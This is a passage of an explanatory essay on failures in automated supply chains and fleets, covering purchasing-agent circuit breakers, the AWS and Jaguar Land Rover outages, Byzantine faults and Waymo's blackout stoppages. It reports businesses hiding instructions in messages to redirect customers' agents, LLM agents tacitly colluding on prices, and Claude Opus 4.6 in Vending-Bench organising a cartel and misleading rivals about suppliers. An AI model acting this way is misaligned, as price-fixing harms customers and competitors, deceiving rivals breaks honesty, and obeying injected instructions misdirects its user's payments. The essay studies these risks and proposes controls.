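A stock exchange can halt all trading because every trade passes through it. Most parts are not sold through such an exchange. A motor maker receives its own customers' orders but cannot see what those customers ordered from its competitors. A firm can halt its own purchasing agent, and a platform that many firms use could halt all the orders on it, but neither could halt a whole supply chain.

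The pause would also have to last longer. A trading program can get new prices in five seconds, but a purchasing agent may have to wait days for new sales figures or a supplier's reply, while the factory keeps using parts. Suppose a factory uses 100 motors a day, has 500 in stock and waits ten working days for deliveries. If a circuit breaker stops new orders for three days, the motors already on order keep arriving at first, but two weeks later there are three days without deliveries, and the stock drops to 200. An eight-day pause would use up the stock and stop production for three days.

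The pause is therefore safe only if there is enough stock to last through it, but purchasing agents are most likely to rush to buy and trigger the circuit breaker when stock is low.

A better model is limit up–limit down, which lets ordinary trading continue and blocks only trades at extreme prices. A firm could let its agent order up to 50% more than the average weekly order of the past five weeks without approval. If the average is 500 motors and the agent tries to order 1,200, then 750 go through, and the factory keeps receiving motors while a person finds out what has happened and decides about the other 450.

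In the experiments so far, the closest thing to such a band is the spending cap that Long and colleagues describe as a brake on panic buying. That cap was a fixed total, whereas a band moves with the firm's actual orders. The band's weakness is that it also moves with mistaken orders. If a faulty agent orders the maximum every week, the limit rises from 750 motors to 825 in the second week and about 920 in the third. A person therefore has to investigate the first time the agent reaches the limit, instead of letting the band adjust.

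Restarting trading is also harder than on an exchange. If a platform releases all its held orders at once, suppliers see a sudden jump in demand and may expand production. An exchange's opening auction handles a similar rush by finding a price at which buyers and sellers match. A supplier with a fixed price has to ration its parts instead, which again leads buyers to inflate their orders. The platform could release the held orders in stages and mark them as delayed, so that suppliers don't mistake them for new demand.

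### The first offer wins

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules that their owners could read. No such rules determine what an LLM agent buys or sells, so researchers have to watch these agents in simulated markets to find out how they behave. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, is an open-source simulated market in which one set of agents acts for customers and another for businesses. In the main experiments, customers wanted things such as a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work by a building contractor. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

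The customers' agents strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first. All the models had this bias, and the researchers estimated that a faster answer had 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better one. If an agent is ten times as likely to accept the first of two offers as the second, it accepts the first about 91% of the time, even if the second is cheaper. A business would then gain more from answering faster than from lowering its price. Competition on speed has already led financial firms to use programs that trade within milliseconds.

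When the search returned more businesses, the customers' agents still contacted only a few of them, and the results tended to get worse. The researchers also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents by inventing awards, claiming to be popular or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tricks, but with some other models, including GPT-4o, the strongest attack diverted all the payments to the dishonest businesses.

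The bias towards first offers may be the easiest of these problems to fix, since the market's rules can remove the advantage of speed. A marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline, as the contract net does with bids, and then show them in random order. The agent might still prefer whichever offer it reads first, but a business could not get that place by being fast. For standard parts, a buyer could have an ordinary program rank the offers by price and delivery date, and use the language model only for the messages. *Magentic Marketplace* found that small changes to the rules of such markets lead to meaningful differences in outcomes, so it makes sense to test rule changes before using them with real money.

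### Rival agents that keep prices high

Another danger is that agents which should compete stop doing so. Suppose two firms sell a similar product that costs each of them $1.00 to make, and 1,000 customers choose between the two firms and not buying at all. In a common model of such choices, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 at prices p₁ and p₂ is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

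The table shows what each firm earns per round.

| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and charge $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| Firm 1 undercuts with $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

At $1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone. At $1.92, both earn about 50% more, but each could earn another $73 in the current round by undercutting the other. If the rival responds by returning to $1.47, the firm that undercut it earns $115 less in every following round than it would have at the high price, so a single such round more than cancels the gain. Two firms that understand this can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

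Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM agents would collude on prices. They had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent received the history of prices, sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. The agents couldn't contact each other and nobody told them to collude, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level.

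How much the agents overcharged depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents told not to take actions that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that a price below the competitor's usually sells more units, though both pairs charged too much. An analysis of the agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. A manager could write the instruction about profitability simply to protect profits, with no thought of a cartel.

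There is some evidence of a similar effect outside simulations, though it comes from software that did not run on language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, inferring from price patterns which ones had switched to pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had switched.

Agents that can exchange messages may collude more openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several LLM agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They order stock from suppliers by email and can email each other. Andon Labs instructs them to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. Andon Labs (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to charge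 $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good suppliers secret.

This was one company's description of selected episodes, so it doesn't show how often a model would do this. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified its setting as a simulation. An instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages behaviour that a careful firm would forbid. Still, the episode shows that a capable model can organise a cartel without anyone suggesting it.

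The two kinds of coordination need different controls. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal in the United States and the European Union, and agents that reach one by email leave a record of it. A firm can block its pricing agent from contacting competitors and review its messages. When agents learn not to undercut each other without communicating, there is no agreement to find, and US law generally permits firms to match each other's prices independently. A regulator or a careful owner would have to test the agent in a simulated market. One useful test is to have a rival cut its price and see whether the agent punishes the rival with low prices for longer than the agent's short-term profit justifies.

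### Agreement between buyer and supplier

Some coordination between firms is useful. A factory and its motor supplier need to agree on quantities and dates, and a lack of communication between firms was one cause of the swings in the Beer Game. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) proposed that LLM agents of different companies could reach such agreements by themselves. They call this *consensus-seeking* and designed several procedures for it, which they tried out in a case study on stock levels. They argue that older systems for automatic coordination were too expensive for smaller firms to join, while LLM agents can negotiate in ordinary language.

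For example, a factory's agent asks for 200 motors by Friday. The supplier's agent replies that it can make only 120 by then and offers the other 80 a week later. The factory's agent checks its production plan, finds it needs 140 in the first week, and asks whether 20 could come from stock reserved for another customer. If the supplier agrees, both plans contain the same numbers. Without this exchange, the factory might have ordered 300 hoping to get 200, and the supplier might have built up capacity for demand that didn't exist.

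If both agents rely on the same faulty sales forecast, they will quickly agree on the wrong quantity, and neither will have a reason to question it. In *Helicase*, Long and colleagues count the proposal by Jannelli and colleagues among the promising early uses of LLM agents. But they point to newer research in which such agents showed the same biases as managers and could make confidently wrong decisions if nothing checked them. An agreement between two firms can also shift a shortage onto a firm that took no part in it, like the customer in the example whose reserved motors went to someone else.

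Real companies have used negotiating programs for several years, mostly with a person on the other side. Walmart's case is the best known. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada in which a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiated payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers, within limits Walmart had set. It reached agreement with 64% of them, against Walmart's target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending under negotiation. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, 68% of negotiations succeeded.

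These are real contracts, which makes them more persuasive than any simulation. But the suppliers were people who could walk away, complain or ring someone at Walmart, so the pilot provides little evidence about what happens when both sides use agents. DeWitt worked for Walmart, and the article has no comparison group of similar suppliers who negotiated with a person. The chatbot also predates today's LLM agents and followed a structured script.

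### Contracts, reputation, law and human review

The simulated markets leave out several restraints on real firms, such as long contracts. The agents in the pricing experiment could change their prices every round, whereas a car maker may fix the price of a part for a year or more. A long contract slows both price wars and panic buying. It also gives people time to notice a mistake before the next negotiation, although it can lock the firm into the mistake if they notice too late.

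Reputation works against the bias towards first offers, because a contractor who always answers first but does poor work will eventually lose customers if the agents can see reliable reviews. In a market where each customer buys only once, the contractor can keep winning orders. Real buyers of machine parts usually check a new supplier's quality before they place a large order, and many buy from the same few suppliers for years. First-offer bias should therefore do less damage there than in a market for restaurant meals, except when a usual supplier fails and the agent has to find a new one within hours.

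A firm generally cannot escape its obligations by blaming its software, so it has good reason to limit what an agent may promise. In a simulation, where no one enforces the law, an agent can break a promise or join a cartel and lose only a few points. Simulations could therefore make agents look more reckless than they would be under a firm's own rules. But even in a real market the model doesn't pay the fine, so fines can deter misconduct only through the people who write the agent's instructions and check its messages.

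The effect of human review is the hardest to estimate. A purchasing manager might check an unusual deal before it goes through, but nobody does this in the simulations. Walmart, however, automated its negotiations partly because it had more than 100,000 suppliers, and its buyers had no time to negotiate with many of the smaller ones. If a buyer needs ten minutes to review a deal, 10,000 deals would take more than 1,600 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Firms will probably have people review only the deals that cross some limit, and a cartel price of $2.50 for a snack would not cross it.

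## Shutdowns through shared computer systems: Amazon Web Services and Jaguar Land Rover

The trading programs of 2010 did damage by reacting to each other. Machines can also stop together without exchanging messages if they all depend on the same computer system. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once because they share a component, a program or a condition. In a *cascade*, one part fails first and then causes the parts that depend on it to fail.

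In the autumn of 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, disrupted online services for more than 14 hours. That same autumn, a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped factories in five countries for about five weeks.

### How an address record at AWS lost its addresses

AWS divides its cloud into regions. The fault of 19 and 20 October 2025 hit the Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular. It began in DynamoDB, a database that AWS's customers use and many of AWS's own services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's network address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Requests to that address go to a large and changing set of machines that distribute them, so software has to keep the address records up to date.

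AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that do this. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive requests. Three Enactors copy the newest plan into the address records. The three run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails. The sequence on the night of the outage was as follows, with invented plan numbers:

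1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts updating the records one by one. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 140 and quickly updates all the records.
4. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140.
5. At the same time, A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and overwrites plan 140 with plan 100. A's only check took place at the start, when plan 100 was still new.
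6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because of its age. Plan 100 is now the plan in force, so the main record loses all its addresses.

The deletion also stopped all the Enactors, including the spares, from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two programs acts first. Checking a plan before applying it and deleting old plans are both sensible, but the combination failed because A's check was out of date by the time A acted on it. A purchasing agent that checks stock in the morning and orders in the afternoon can make the same mistake.

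### Why recovery took longer than the repair

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main address record loses its addresses |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | All address records are back |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new servers again, though many requests still fail |
| 10:36 a.m. | New servers get their network connections at normal speed |
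| 1:50 p.m. | Server rental is back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The disruption ends |

The repair took a little over two and a half hours, and the recovery took almost 12 more. Most of the delay came from backlogs. AWS rents out servers as well as databases, and a management program has to check every physical server every few minutes. Each check renews a *lease*, which the program needs to start anything new on that server. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all.

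An invented example shows why this went wrong. Suppose the program can renew 100 leases a minute, and an attempt expires after five minutes in the queue. With 300 leases to renew, it finishes in three minutes. With 3,000, it renews the first 500, and then every attempt it reaches has already expired. If it spends as long on an expired attempt as on a valid one, and puts each failed attempt back at the end of the queue, it never catches up.

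AWS calls this state congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, but the program that connects new servers to the network now had a backlog.

Some new servers therefore came into use before their connections worked. They failed automatic health checks even when nothing was wrong with them, and AWS's software responded by taking machines out of service, then bringing them back when the next check succeeded. This safety mechanism makes sense when one machine fails, but here it reduced capacity when AWS needed all of it. At 9:36 the engineers switched off part of the automatic response, which returned all the healthy machines to use.

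The fault also affected the tools people needed for control. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and until 1:25 a.m. some customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their servers. An operator that directed its robots through such a console could have been unable to command them even if the robots themselves were working.

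UK air traffic control had a similar failure in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*, two messages collided within about a millisecond in old software and corrupted flight data. NATS, which runs the system, restored it within three and a half hours, but airline schedules remained disrupted for several days.

### Warehouses and factories during the outage

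The evidence from warehouses is limited. GeekWire collected posts from Amazon customers whose orders did not arrive that Monday, and from warehouse workers who described downtime, in one case for an entire day. These anonymous posts can't show how many warehouses stopped, or whether the robots, the order system or something else was at fault. Outside Amazon, Starbucks could not take mobile orders through its app (Riddle and O'Brien, 2025).

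During an earlier AWS outage, in December 2021, some Amazon delivery drivers could keep making stops by putting their phones in airplane mode and staying logged in to the routing app, two of Amazon's delivery partners told Fortune (2021). This worked only for drivers who already had routes, and the others had nothing to do. Like the drivers with routes, a warehouse cart that loses its connection can continue to the end of its released route, though that route lasts seconds instead of a day.

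Car factories avoided widespread shutdowns during the AWS outage of October 2025, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack*, even though some carmakers rely heavily on AWS. Volkswagen, for example, uses it to connect 43 sites and more than 1,200 AI applications. One reason may be that servers already running kept working throughout. A factory could carry on if its programs were already running and needed neither DynamoDB nor a new server. The carmakers may also have used other AWS regions.

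### Why Jaguar Land Rover stopped all its plants

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Group, shut down its own systems within hours of a *ransomware* attack on 31 August 2025. Ransomware encrypts data so that the owner can't use it. The shutdown halted factories in England, Slovakia, Brazil, India and China, according to *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The article's unnamed sources blame a Russian group, and the authorities are still examining whether the Russian state was involved. JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes the shutdown as a precaution. Production restarted on 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November.

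The factory machinery probably suffered little damage. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British organisation that ranks cyber incidents by their financial impact, saw a risk that the attackers had reached the systems controlling the machines, but judged from the restart in early October that serious harm to those systems was unlikely. If so, the robots could still work but stood idle for five weeks because the computer systems around them were off.

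A car factory depends on those systems at every step. A scheduling program sets the sequence of cars on the line, an ordering program requests matching seats from a supplier, and dealers need a sales system to register the finished car. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that JLR's systems for production, ordering and sales were interconnected and that the company could not isolate individual plants or functions. The magazine gives no source for this, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that unusually few technical details had become public.

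Goldman and colleagues give another reason. The ransomware could encrypt backup servers as well as the main ones, and the shutdown kept the attackers from taking over the whole network. The attackers had entered months earlier and were already inside in June, when JLR updated software and rebuilt an ageing manufacturing server after a different hacker had published signs of a break-in. Even a plant with its own scheduling system would have had to make sure no attackers were in that system before the plant could run safely.

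The same doubt slowed the restart. JLR's former head of information security explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that the company called more than 30,000 employees on site to reset their passwords in person. In a remote reset, an attacker in control of a stolen account could have chosen the new password. JLR restored systems outside the factory floor first. Its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, lists more capacity for invoicing, the distribution of spare parts and a financial system. Car production resumed almost two weeks later.

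### What the stoppage cost, and who paid

The shutdown was a common-cause failure within JLR, because every plant lost the same systems at once. It then cascaded to JLR's nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and the thousands more companies that supply them, which lost their orders even though the attackers had not touched their computers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts this with the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted thousands of firms directly and simultaneously.

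The centre estimated a loss to the UK economy of £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and more than 5,000 affected UK organisations. It published these figures in October, before anyone knew how quickly JLR would recover, which greatly affects the total. Each week without production cost JLR's UK factories £108 million in the centre's model, or about £540 million over five weeks. For the period after 8 October, the centre assumed a steady rise to full production in early January, so JLR would lose an average of half its production for almost 13 weeks, at a cost of roughly £690 million.

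But JLR says production was back to normal by mid-November. A steady rise in production over five and a half weeks would cost about £290 million, or £400 million less. The suppliers' losses would also be smaller, because the centre calculated them from the same production assumptions. The £1.9 billion estimate, which articles were still repeating in 2026, is therefore probably too high, unless other costs were much larger than expected.

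JLR's accounts can't settle the question, because other things affected its results at the same time. JLR (2025) reports a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items from July to September, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, but US tariffs contributed to the loss. JLR (2026) reports that revenue in the following quarter was 39% lower than a year earlier, partly because new cars took time to reach dealers around the world and partly because the company was phasing out old Jaguar models.

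Suppliers urgently needed cash because they still had to pay wages and rent. One dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff. JLR set up £500 million of financing that let qualifying suppliers receive money as soon as JLR scheduled production. The UK Government also guaranteed part of a commercial bank's loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion (*Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). JLR would repay the loan over five years and use it to support its supply chain. Such guarantees typically cover up to 80% of the lender's risk.

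*UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover* (Mahajan, 2025) reports that the business secretary had to instruct the government's export credit agency to provide the guarantee because the deal fell outside its normal criteria. There was a good case for the guarantee, since the suppliers had no influence over JLR's computer security. But if large firms can expect such help, they have less reason to pay for systems that would make it unnecessary.

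### Three controllers and one shared cause

AWS had three Enactors and JLR had backup servers, but in both cases one cause could disable the original and the spare. The effect of a shared cause is easy to underestimate. Suppose a warehouse has three controllers, any of which can run it alone, and each is down 1% of the time. If their faults are independent, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of the time, which is about half a minute a year.

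Now suppose all three run the same program, and a bug in it stops them all 0.1% of the time. This adds almost nine hours a year, so a complete failure becomes about a thousand times as likely. In general, with n controllers that each fail independently with probability p and a shared cause with probability c, the probability that all are down is

c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

| Controllers | Warehouse down per year, independent faults only | With the shared cause |
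|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 8.8 hours |

The second controller is clearly worth buying. The third saves less than an hour of downtime a year and the fourth saves almost nothing, whereas halving the shared cause would save more than four hours.

The size of a shared cause is hard to measure. Something that happens once in ten years will probably not appear in two years of fault records, so the controllers will look independent. AWS's race condition, for example, could occur only if one Enactor was unusually slow while another was cleaning up. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design by listing everything the controllers have in common, such as power, network, software, passwords and maintenance staff.

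### Controllers that send false messages

The calculation assumes that a failed controller stops sending messages. One that keeps sending them, some of them false, can do more harm. AWS's customer support site had this problem during the outage. AWS had designed the site to bypass a system that supplies account data if that system did not respond successfully. The system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

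In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out how large a group has to be to cope with false messages. In their story, a commander sends an order to other generals, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal generals must reach the same decision, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. Lamport and colleagues proved that this is possible with ordinary messages only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of traitors. Tolerating one traitor therefore takes four members, and tolerating two takes seven.

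An example with three controllers shows why a smaller group fails. Controller A decides whether the carts stop or go. B receives "stop" from A, but C reports that A sent it "go". Either A sent two different orders or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which because it receives the same messages in both cases. Since C may be the one misreporting, B has to follow A's order and stop. But if A did send C "go", C faces the same uncertainty and has to go, so half the carts stop and the other half drive into them.

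A fourth controller, D, solves the problem if B, C and D send each other the command they received from A and follow the majority. If A is faulty and sends "stop" to B and C but "go" to D, all three have two reports of "stop" and one of "go", so they all stop. If A works correctly and sends "stop" but D is faulty, B and C each receive "stop" from A and from each other, so they stop whatever D reports.

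This protection takes many messages. The four controllers need nine messages for one decision. With the original method, seven controllers that tolerate two faulty ones need 156, because they also have to report what others reported to them. Later methods need far fewer. Digital signatures that nobody can forge also help, because they prevent C from misreporting A's order.

The proof sets a limit on how many members may be faulty, and identical software makes it easy to exceed that limit. A group of ten controllers can tolerate three that send false messages. If all ten run the same program and an unusual sensor reading triggers a bug in it, all ten agree on the same wrong decision.

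### Faulty robots in swarms

A swarm robot that relies on its neighbours for information can pick up false information from them, although researchers often describe swarms as robust because no single robot is essential. Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and Marco Dorigo (2018) tested this risk in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology in a Swarm Robotics Collective Decision Making Scenario*. Their simulated robots drove over black and white tiles and had to agree which colour was more common, while some robots behaved wrongly.

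The researchers compared an existing method for reaching agreement in a robot swarm with one that used a *blockchain*, a shared record that many robots store and no single robot can rewrite. A program on the blockchain identified and excluded faulty robots. The blockchain method did clearly better when the swarm contained faulty robots.

Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) moved on to physical robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. To report an estimate, a robot had to stake digital tokens. It earned tokens if its report was close to the swarm's combined estimate and lost its stake if the report was far off. A robot that kept sending false reports ran out of tokens and lost its influence, without a central coordinator having to judge it.

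Suppose 40% of the tiles are white and three of ten robots always report 0%. A plain average gives 28%. If the swarm discards the three reports that don't fit, it gets the right answer. But if seven of the ten have the same camera defect and report 0%, the three accurate robots are the ones that don't fit, and they lose their tokens. The method therefore offers no protection when most of the robots share a flaw.

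Robots of the same make often share flaws. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several walking robots, including humanoids, from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within radio range could take control of one robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers did not report an outbreak. Disconnecting a fleet of these robots from the internet is not enough to isolate it, because the robots can still connect to each other over Bluetooth.

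### Separate cells, fallbacks, updates and varied software

A company can limit a shared failure by dividing its operation into *cells*, each with its own computers, data and passwords. Suppose five plants share a scheduling system that is down for nine hours a year. All five stop together, and the company loses 45 plant-hours. If each plant runs its own system with a smaller support team, each system might be down for 18 hours a year, doubling the loss to 90 plant-hours. But the plants would rarely stop at the same time, so suppliers would keep most of their orders, and an attack on one plant would be less likely to require a government rescue.

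AWS chose a single address plan for each region because that made capacity easier to manage, which is a reasonable argument for sharing. Cells can also have hidden links to each other. During the outage, users of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing data, could not run queries with one type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. A company can find such links by disconnecting a cell on a quiet day to see what stops.

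InfoQ reports that the outage revived debate about the common suggestion of keeping a copy of the data in another region. DynamoDB customers with such copies could keep using them, but changes were slow to pass between Northern Virginia and the other regions. A warehouse coordinator that switches to a copy ten minutes out of date may send a cart to fetch a load that has already left.

A *local fallback* lets machines continue for a while on the last instructions they received, as Amazon's drivers did in 2021. It is comparatively cheap and works well for outages that last hours. A factory could store the next day's production sequence on its own computers, but it would also need the parts. At JLR's rate of about 1,000 cars a day, and assuming parts worth £20,000 per car, each day of extra stock would tie up £20 million, so no factory could afford to stock enough parts for a five-week shutdown.

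The stored instructions also need an expiry time, because a plant that reconnects may otherwise act on an old plan, much as Enactor A did. A fallback on the same network, with the same passwords, would have been little help against ransomware that also targeted backups.

*Staged updates* limit the damage a faulty update can do. The operator of 1,000 robots can update ten, wait a day, update another 100, and then update the rest. CrowdStrike released its faulty update of July 2024 without such stages, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them failed as soon as they loaded it, so a small trial group would probably have revealed the problem.

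A small first group is more likely to miss rare faults. If a bug appears once in 10,000 robot-days, ten robots have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a day, while the full fleet will encounter it every ten days on average. Staging also delays urgent repairs. If attackers already know about a flaw like Unitree's, the robots updated last stay vulnerable while the first group tests the fix. An operator may then shorten the stages and accept more risk of a bad update.

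*Varied software* addresses the shared cause directly, but it is the most expensive of these remedies. Three controllers with three different programs need three development teams, and every later change has to be made and tested three times. The programs may still share mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of the same program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together far more often than independent faults would explain. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two different programs are still likely to be safer than two copies of one, but a company can't multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent.

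Most warehouses would do better to vary only the part that has to work when everything else fails. A simple program that brings carts to a safe state needs no route planning and no cloud connection, so a second team could write it at modest cost.

Much of AWS's response aimed to limit automatic reactions and practise recovery. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove, a way to slow incoming work as queues grow, and tests of the recovery procedure that had collapsed. A robot operator can test recovery too by regularly restarting a whole fleet from a standstill, though each restart loses some production.

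The company that decides whether to pay for such measures often bears only part of the cost of a failure. Airlines and other organisations bore almost all the cost of the NATS outage. JLR bore more than half the estimated loss from its shutdown, which gave it a strong reason to invest in prevention, but its suppliers bore much of the rest. A small firm that makes parts for one carmaker has little power to demand separate plant networks or a tested restart plan, even though it may go bankrupt before the carmaker does.

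## One human team, many vehicles: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A fleet can stop even when every vehicle in it works, if too many vehicles need a person's help at once. This happened to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Warehouses could have the same problem, but their operators rarely have to explain such a failure in public. Waymo's cars stopped where people could film them, and the company later had to answer questions from a state regulator and the city's elected council.

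Waymo's cars drive themselves. When a car's software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who can advise it on the safest action but doesn't steer the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. A remote assistant is one kind of *human supervisor*, a person who watches several agents, answers their requests and can intervene.

### The evening of 20 December

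A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers, about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also request confirmation from a human assistant before going, and wait at the crossing until they get an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

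The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and from the mayor's text messages, quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
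| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the recall |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo's managers later said they hadn't stopped the service sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Service resumed the next day.

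The city's emergency managers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor got through quickly because he could contact Waymo's executives directly. Meanwhile, robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

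Some experts suspected at first that the cars had lost their phone connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states this as a fact. Waymo's filing gives the number of requests as the only cause. Some cars may have lost their signal too, but a long queue of requests is enough to explain why they stopped at crossings.

### 1,593 stoppages, but only 829 cars

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages between noon and 11 p.m. on the day of the blackout. Its cars stopped almost twice each on average, since 829 of them entered the blackout area during those hours. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, and Local News Matters both mistook the number of stoppages for the number of vehicles and reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That would be more than Waymo's whole fleet in the city, which Axios put at about 1,000.

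Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret. The Commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help, so a car that waited 90 seconds at a dark crossing doesn't count. But Waymo says that its total includes ordinary stops, such as those behind another stationary vehicle, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received.

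In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, 63 by SFCTA's count. CBS News describes these cars as stopped in intersections, but Waymo's figure for retrievals includes cars that had parked out of the way.

The Commission asked Waymo how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its reply. Durations would be the most useful figures for judging the harm, because a hundred hour-long stops could have closed off whole districts, which is much worse than the nuisance of a thousand two-minute stops.

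### How a queue gets out of hand

To see how quickly such a queue can grow, suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each send one request every two hours and an assistant takes a minute to answer each one. The cars send 400 requests an hour and ten assistants can answer 600, so cars rarely wait.

When the lights go out, each moving car sends four requests an hour. At first the fleet sends 3,200 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 2,600 an hour, or 43 a minute. This growth slows because a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach any more crossings and sends no further requests. Even so, half the fleet is standing still after about 15 minutes. The queue levels off at 650 cars, when the 150 still moving send the 600 requests an hour that the assistants can answer. By then, a car waits about 65 minutes for an answer.

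In this example, no car has broken down, and the assistants are answering more requests than on a normal day. But the number of cars one person can look after, which robotics researchers call the *fan-out*, has fallen from 120 to 15. The fan-out here is the time between a car's requests divided by the time an answer takes.

Waymo's managers said in March 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, or about 36 per assistant. If an answer takes a minute, the assistants can keep up as long as each car sends a request no more than once every 36 minutes on average. But a fleet-wide average can hide a local surge, because all the cars in one city may start sending requests within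 the same hour.

### More staff, fewer requests, grouped answers or a safe default

The table shows where the queue in the example levels off after different changes.

| Change | Cars waiting | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 65 minutes |
| 20 assistants instead of ten | 500 | 25 minutes |
| Two requests per car per hour instead of four | 500 | 50 minutes |
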